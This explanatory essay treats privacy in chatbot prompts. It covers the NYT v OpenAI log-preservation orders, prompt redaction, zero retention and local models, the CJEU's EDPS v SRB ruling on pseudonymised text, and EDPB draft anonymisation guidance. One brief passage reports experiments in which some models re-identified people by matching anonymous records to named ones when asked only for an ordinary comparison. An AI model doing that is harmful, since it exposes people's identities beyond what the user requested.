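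On 9 March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They date from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The parties still had to discuss how to protect users' privacy (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026).

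In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding its search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users (24matins, 2026, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

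The case shows why it matters who redacts a prompt and when. OpenAI's tool may remove a passport number from the copy it gives the lawyers, but the number can remain in the original log. If the user's own computer removes the number before sending the prompt, OpenAI has no unredacted copy to disclose.

### Many chats and one account

A filter that checks each prompt separately can miss details that identify a user only when combined. A user might mention her job at a piano factory in March, her twins in May and her bus route in June. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can combine these details, and so can anyone who obtains the account's history.

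If the placeholder [PERSON_2] means Ruth's husband in every chat, the chatbot can follow the family's story from one chat to the next and give better advice, but the clues about him also stay linked. Restarting the numbering in each chat would do little to stop the provider from linking them, because the chats are already connected through her account. It could help if someone later separated the chats from the account, as in the court's sample.

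The software around a model can also add information that the user never typed. Iyyer and colleagues saw a coding tool quote the account holder's email address when they asked models who had written a text. A filter that checks only the user's message would miss an address that the tool supplied.

Uploaded files need the same checks as typed messages. National Law Review's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026) notes that exposure often begins with uploads of raw documents, customer messages or technical logs. Redaction can protect the other people in those files better than it protects the user. If an employee uploads 500 complaints, the employee's chatbot account identifies the employee but not the customers. Once the filter has removed the customers' names and account numbers, the provider would have to identify them from the content of their complaints.

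### Zero retention and local models

Some business contracts offer zero retention, under which the provider promises not to store a prompt or its answer once the model has finished. This leaves nothing to steal, review or train on later. But the provider still receives the full text, and the customer has to trust it to keep the promise and apply it to every part of the service, including any search tools.

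A promise to delete text after a set period is weaker, because a court can require a company to keep text that it would normally delete. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to start preserving potentially relevant outputs. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* explains that the order covered temporary chats and text from paying business customers that OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days. Judge Stein left the order in place that June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Anyone relying on zero retention should check what the contract says about legal orders.

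Running the model locally avoids sending prompts to a provider. In the PAPILLON test, the local model scored about seven points lower on quality than GPT-4o-mini did when it was sent everything, but both models date from 2024, so the gap for a particular task may be very different now. Local models can also handle more than simple requests. In the AURA experiments, Li and colleagues found that downloadable models could rewrite interviews about as well as GPT-4.1.

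A local model needs a powerful enough computer, and conversations stored on that computer can still be stolen or demanded by a court. If the model searches the web, its search terms may contain details the user wanted to keep private. Polishing Ruth's email takes no web search and little skill, so a small local model could probably do it without her redacting anything. For a harder task that needs a remote model, a filter can keep the passport number on her laptop, while zero retention limits how long the provider stores the story of the factory and the school bus.

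## When European law treats pseudonymised text as anonymous

When a user replaces the names in a prompt with placeholders and keeps the list of real names on a laptop, the chatbot provider receives the prompt without the list. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so what the provider may do with the prompt depends partly on whether it is still personal data. Hospitals and archives face the same question when they send out coded text and keep the key. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025), which concerned written comments that an EU agency sent to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names.

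### The Banco Popular comments

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular Español into resolution and wrote down or converted its investors' holdings. To decide whether to compensate them, the SRB had Deloitte estimate whether they would have done better in an ordinary insolvency, and invited the investors to comment on the result.

Investors first had to prove who they were and what they had owned. Those who qualified answered seven questions on an online form. The SRB received 23,822 comments, most of them duplicates, from 2,855 people, and gave each comment a random 33-digit code. It sent Deloitte the 1,104 comments that dealt with the valuation. Only the SRB could match a code to a person, but the SRB staff who read the comments couldn't see the names.

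Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed that the SRB should have told people. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court of Justice interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

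### Opinions as personal data

Information is personal data if it relates to a person and that person is identified or identifiable. The General Court had held that the supervisor couldn't assume the comments related to their authors just because they expressed opinions. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that personal opinions, as an expression of someone's thinking, are "necessarily closely linked to that person". In an earlier case it had treated an examiner's remarks on an exam script as information about both the examiner and the candidate.

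A comment such as "the valuation ignores the bank's property" states no fact about its author and contains nothing a redaction tool would remove, but it still relates to the author. By the same reasoning, an unsigned peer review relates to the reviewer, so it is personal data if someone could identify the reviewer. Newer models can do that for many academics.

### Whose ability to identify counts

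The supervisor argued that coded data stays personal for everyone as long as somebody holds the key. The Court of Justice rejected this. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which held the key, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could not undo the safeguards and they really prevented it from identifying the commenters by other means, "such as cross-checking with other factors". Under this view, usually called the relative approach, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*).

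The second condition is harder to meet for free text than for a row of numbers, because a comment can identify its author even when a random code replaces their name. Suppose an investor had written, "We put everything from the sale of the family cannery into Popular shares." If a local newspaper had reported the sale, Deloitte wouldn't need the SRB's key to identify the investor.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national regulators agree on common guidance, builds on the judgment in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The table applies the judgment and the draft to the SRB's comments.

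| Who has the coded comments | Whose ability to identify counts | Personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|---|
| The SRB, with the key | The SRB's | Yes |
| An independent recipient that can't trace the authors | The recipient's | No |
| An independent recipient that can trace them, for example by web search | The recipient's | Yes |
| A contractor working on the SRB's instructions | The SRB's | Yes |
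| Readers of a published version | The readers', including investigative journalists | Yes, if they could reasonably trace an author |

The contractor's row covers many uses of chatbots. If a company sends coded customer messages to a provider that acts on its instructions, and the company can still identify the customers, the messages are personal data for both of them. If the provider uses the messages for its own purposes, such as training a model, its own ability to identify people affects whether the messages are personal data for it.

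A recipient's inability to identify who wrote a text also doesn't settle whether the text is personal data when the recipient passes it on. If Deloitte had passed the comments to a firm that could reasonably identify who wrote them, the comments would have been personal data for that transfer and for the firm.

The SRB still lost the argument about its privacy statement. An organisation must tell people about the recipients of their data when it collects the data, so the Court of Justice held that only the SRB's own ability to identify those people mattered for this duty.

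The Court of Justice found no need to examine whether Deloitte could in fact have identified anyone, although the supervisor said that nothing prevented this. The judgment therefore establishes that coded text can be anonymous for a recipient, but not that these 1,104 comments were. The Court sent the SRB's other argument, about the right to good administration, back to the General Court.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

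The GDPR's test for whether someone is identifiable comes from Recital 26, part of its explanatory introduction. The test takes into account all the means that the holder of the text or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. That likelihood depends on objective factors such as cost, time, the technology available at the time of processing, and technological developments. Unlike HIPAA's Safe Harbor, the recital doesn't list identifiers, so removing every name and date doesn't guarantee that a text is anonymous.

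Pseudonymised text can count as anonymous even if some risk of identification remains. The Court of Justice disregards a means of identification if the risk is insignificant in reality, because the law forbids identification or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Neither the recital nor the Court sets a percentage threshold for that risk.

The EDPB interprets "means" broadly, to include anything from reading a document to searching the web or running a complex analysis. A company that lacks the skill to identify people still has the means if it could easily hire someone with that skill. Anyone can buy access to web-searching agents, so few organisations could plausibly argue that they don't know how to identify people.

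The board also does not accept a lack of motive as much of a defence, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. Ko and colleagues' experiments support this, because some models matched anonymous records to named ones when the user had asked only for an ordinary comparison.

The EDPB gives a legal ban on identification more weight than a contract that forbids it. Regulators can generally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence that a particular ban doesn't work, for example because nobody enforces it. The parties to a contract, however, can change it or ignore it. A data use agreement can therefore support the case that hospital notes are anonymous for a researcher, but it can't replace technical protection.

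Publishing a text raises the standard for anonymity because the publisher can't choose who reads it. In the earlier case *OC v Commission*, the Court considered a press release that described someone without naming them. It asked whether readers could identify the person by combining the description with information online. Those readers included investigative journalists, who are better at this than most people.

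### The same text at a later date

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 coded interview transcripts. In 2020, paying an investigator €50 an hour to spend eight hours on each would have cost €400,000. If the investigator had correctly named 40 people, each name would have cost €10,000. In 2026, running an agent costs €3 per transcript, or €3,000 in total. If it names the same 40 people, each name costs €75. These figures are invented, but €3 is within the range that Lermen and colleagues paid per profile.

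In 2020 the archive could reasonably have argued that identifying people from the transcripts would take disproportionate effort. That argument is much weaker in 2026, even though the transcripts have not changed. Storing data counts as processing under the GDPR, so "the time of the processing" continues for as long as the archive keeps the transcripts.

The EDPB draws the same conclusion in its draft. Anonymous data becomes personal again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and whoever processes it is accountable. The board recommends periodic checks. It doesn't expect organisations to repeat an assessment just because it has replaced its old guidance, but they can't rely on a result that new technology has made outdated. Organisations also have to consider reasonably foreseeable developments, so a publisher that tests a transcript against today's best model should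 also allow for the next one being more capable.

Cheaper searches don't affect every text equally. The EDPB notes that most known techniques are already cheap to run, and that the remaining difficulty is often finding the extra information they need. It expects AI agents to reduce this cost too, at least where the sources are public. But if nobody reported a hospital patient's accident, searches might cost a hundredth as much and the patient would be no more likely to be identified.

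Precision also matters in law. The EDPB doesn't consider an attack effective if, for example, someone infers the salaries of all an organisation's employees but gets only one right and can't tell which. The case is different when a model reliably marks its good guesses, as Wen and Li's strongest agents did for interviewees with a public profile.

Under the draft guidelines, a dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, so an attack that identifies very few people can still show that the dataset isn't anonymous. If Wen and Li matched even a few of Anthropic's interviews to the right people, the collection isn't anonymous, however many other attempts failed. The publisher could separate the exposed interviews from the rest, but it would first have to find them all. The participants' consent might make publication lawful without making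 the interviews anonymous.

### Singling out, linkability and inference

Before the new draft, European regulators relied on a 2014 opinion from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. It asked whether someone could still do any of three things with the data:

- single out one person's record
- link records about the same person
- infer something about a person

Free text does badly on all of them. Ruth Calder's redacted message is almost certainly the only one in the collection that mentions a closed piano factory, a school bus and twins. Someone could use the mention of the factory to link the message to a post on another website, and a reader can infer that the family's income has fallen.

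The EDPB's draft keeps the three parts but renames and refines them. "No Record Isolation" requires that the data contain no unique combination of details about one person. Nearly any text longer than a few sentences would fail this part. Text that fails isn't automatically personal data, but the organisation must then examine whether the unique record, perhaps with other information, allows someone to single out the person behind it. Data that passes all three parts counts as anonymous without further analysis.

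The draft also limits the inferences that count to those that concern an identifiable person, are liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and depend on the data rather than on general knowledge. GPT-4's guess that a programmer who clears snow is a man wouldn't count, because it relies on a general belief about who does that chore. A diagnosis inferred from details in a patient's note would count if someone could identify the patient.

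The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference depends on a person's record by repeating it on data that leaves out that record. If the result is the same, the inference didn't depend on the record. Differential privacy relies on a similar comparison, but an organisation can run the EDPB's check without adding noise to the text.

### Court judgments under a strict reading

The 2014 opinion also contained a stricter idea, that detailed records stripped of their identifiers remain personal data for everyone if the organisation keeps the originals. *The GDPR and Unstructured Data* (Weitzenboeck, Lison and colleagues, 2022) argued that this makes it virtually impossible to anonymise text while the original exists.

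Court judgments are hard to anonymise because the court has to keep the original, and anyone with both versions can match them by the sequence of events, even if every name is gone. The court could make the published text anonymous only by changing the facts and reasoning that people read judgments for, which would make it useless to them.

Weitzenboeck and colleagues favoured a risk-based reading, under which the test is how likely identification is in practice. Recital 26 of the GDPR supports this reading because it lists the cost and time of identification as factors, and these would be irrelevant if text counted as personal data whenever an original existed. The Court of Justice used much the same reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* when it refused to treat pseudonymised data as personal for everyone.

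Regulators have a reasonable case for strictness. In the SRB case, the EDPB warned that organisations could remove data's legal protection by sending it to someone without the key. That recipient might then publish it or send it abroad with no duties under the GDPR, even though the people described would still be at risk. The Court of Justice's rule on later transfers partly addresses this concern, but it helps only if someone checks whether the next recipient can identify those people.

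A risk-based reading isn't always lenient either. It makes it easier to treat a judgment as anonymous in an ordinary tenancy dispute that no newspaper covered, because the court's own copy no longer decides whether the text is personal data. It makes much less difference for a notorious crime that many newspapers reported. As searching gets easier, more judgments will count as personal data under a risk-based test, and the results could end up close to those of the strict reading for any case with press coverage.

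Even then, the court may publish. The GDPR allows organisations to process personal data if they have a legal basis and follow its rules, and the public interest in open justice can provide that basis. Courts that call their judgments anonymous might more accurately describe them as personal data with the names removed. The EDPB likewise tells organisations not to use words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" when people are still identifiable.

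### Guidance and reform in late 2026

The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines are still a draft. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the EDPB may change the text in response. Its draft guidelines on pseudonymisation date from January 2025, before the SRB judgment, and it was still working on the final version in early 2026. If either draft conflicts with the judgment, the judgment prevails.

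In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would add three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as Millendorf reports in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Information would not be personal for an organisation that lacks reasonable means of identifying the person. It also would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might have such means.

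The Commission presented this as taking account of the Court's case law. The first part is close to *EDPS v SRB*. The second part is hard to reconcile with the Court's rule that data can indirectly become personal for an organisation that passes it to someone able to identify people. This part matters more for free text, since a recipient with better search tools may identify people whom the sender couldn't.

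The EDPB and the supervisor opposed the new definition in a joint opinion, and the member states also opposed it. Their governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, announced in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds a provision on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) found that an earlier Council draft, from May, dropped the relative approach from the definition but kept its substance in a recital.

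The European Parliament had no position when White wrote on 22 October, and negotiations on a final text can't start without one. In its *Ranking* (2026), the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, so agreement may take some time. Until then, the existing definition applies.

The Commission proposed a second law at the same time, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force. It amends the EU's AI Act and does not change the GDPR's definition of personal data.

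Even under the Commission's version, the test would be what means an organisation is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. A company that holds coded interviews and pays for a web-searching agent would struggle to show that it has no such means.
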